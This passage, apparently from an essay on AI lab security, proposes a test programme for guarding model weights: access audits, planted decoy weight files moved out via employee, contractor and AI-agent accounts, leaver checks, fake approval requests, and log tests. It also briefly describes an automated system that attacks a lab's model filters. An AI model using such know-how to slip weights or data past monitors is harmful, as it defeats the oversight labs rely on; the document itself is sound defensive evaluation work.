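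### A test programme

An evaluator should start with harmless re-creations of failures that have already happened. The testers should report to someone outside research, and the staff who operate the barrier shouldn't know when a test is coming. The numbers below are for a hypothetical lab and could be stricter.

| Test | What the evaluator does | Result that means failure |
|---|---|---|
| Access lists | Checks everyone who can copy weights, and a random 300 permissions for other restricted files | One unjustified permission to copy weights, or more than three unjustified permissions among the 300 |
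| Marked files | Plants 29 harmless files that look like weights and tries to take them out of the network | Any file gets out without an alarm |
| Leavers | Compares the time when each person left or changed job with the time when their access ended | Any access to weights after departure, or any other restricted access a day later |
| Exceptions | Counts every exception to the rules, with its owner, reason and end date | Any exception without an end date, or exceptions for more than a tenth of a tier |
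| Second approvals | Sends 30 false requests to people who approve access to weights | One approval |
| Logs | Carries out 20 recorded actions and asks the security team to reconstruct them | One missing action, or one action under the wrong name |
| Broken controls | Turns off a filter or alarm in a safe test environment | Nobody notices within a day |

*Access lists* need a full check of everyone who can copy weights and a random sample of the permissions for other files, because a lab may have 20 such people but 100,000 other permissions. If 1 percent of those other permissions were wrong, the evaluator would have about a 5 percent chance of finding no errors in a random 300, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A clean sample is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below 1 percent. For each permission checked, the evaluator should ask what the person is working on this month rather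 than rely on a manager's signature from two years ago.

*Marked files* should contain random numbers in the same format as real weights, plus a hidden pattern that lets the evaluator recognize them later. The evaluator should leave some unlabeled on ordinary research drives, where a forgotten checkpoint might sit, and move some out slowly over several nights. She should try to move files out from an employee's account, a contractor's account and an AI agent's account. If she made 29 attempts, a barrier that catches only 90 percent of them on average would have about a 5 percent chance of catching them all. An alarm that goes off after the whole file has left should count as a miss.

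For *leavers*, the worst case matters more than the average. If a lab removes 99 people's access within an hour and forgets one person's for 60 days, the average is about 15 hours, which hides the 60-day lapse. The evaluator should include people who changed teams and contractors who changed employers, since Boeing lost track of one such contractor. She should also look for access keys these people created, because a key may keep working after its owner's account has closed.

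An exception can be reasonable, but the evaluator should be more worried if the number keeps rising, if nobody remembers why one exists, or if the same executive has approved most of them. She should also ask to see the requests that staff refused. If a lab has 200 approvals and no refusals, its employees may have made only sensible requests, or the second approver may be approving requests regardless of merit.

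The test of *second approvals* uses requests that look plausible but that a careful colleague would question, such as an engineer asking for weights that have nothing to do with her project. If approvers wrongly accept one in ten, a test of 30 requests has about a 96 percent chance of catching at least one wrong approval. The system should grant no real access during the test, even if someone approves a request. Managers shouldn't punish anyone who wrongly approves one, or approvers will start refusing everything.

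The *log* and *broken control* tests address failures in which a company couldn't tell what had happened. FLIR didn't know who had opened its files, and Anthropic's filter setting erased its own evidence. The evaluator should also name a volunteer and ask the security team to list everything he has uploaded in the past two years. If the list takes a month to compile, nobody will request one when an employee under suspicion says he has deleted his files.

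A lab could repeat many of these tests automatically. Anthropic built a system that attacks the filters on its models, and compared it with people who had competed for rewards to break those filters. The system matched the best person in one of 24 comparisons and did better in the other 23. It needed one or two days, while the competitions had taken weeks or months. The comparisons used biology filters, so they don't show that a similar system could find every badly set file permission, but checking permissions seems at least as suitable for automation.

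Know-how is harder to test because there may be no file to plant. The evaluator can check who belongs to a restricted project's chat channels and search other channels for the project's restricted terms. She can also ask an AI assistant about the project from an account that shouldn't have access. None of these checks would detect two researchers discussing the project over lunch, so she should report the results for know-how separately and not let a good score on weights obscure them.

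An evaluator with only one day should ask for a list of the last 50 people who left or changed teams, and check what each person's account could open that morning. She needs no special tools and doesn't have to see any secrets. If the lab can't produce the list by the end of the day, it has failed the test.
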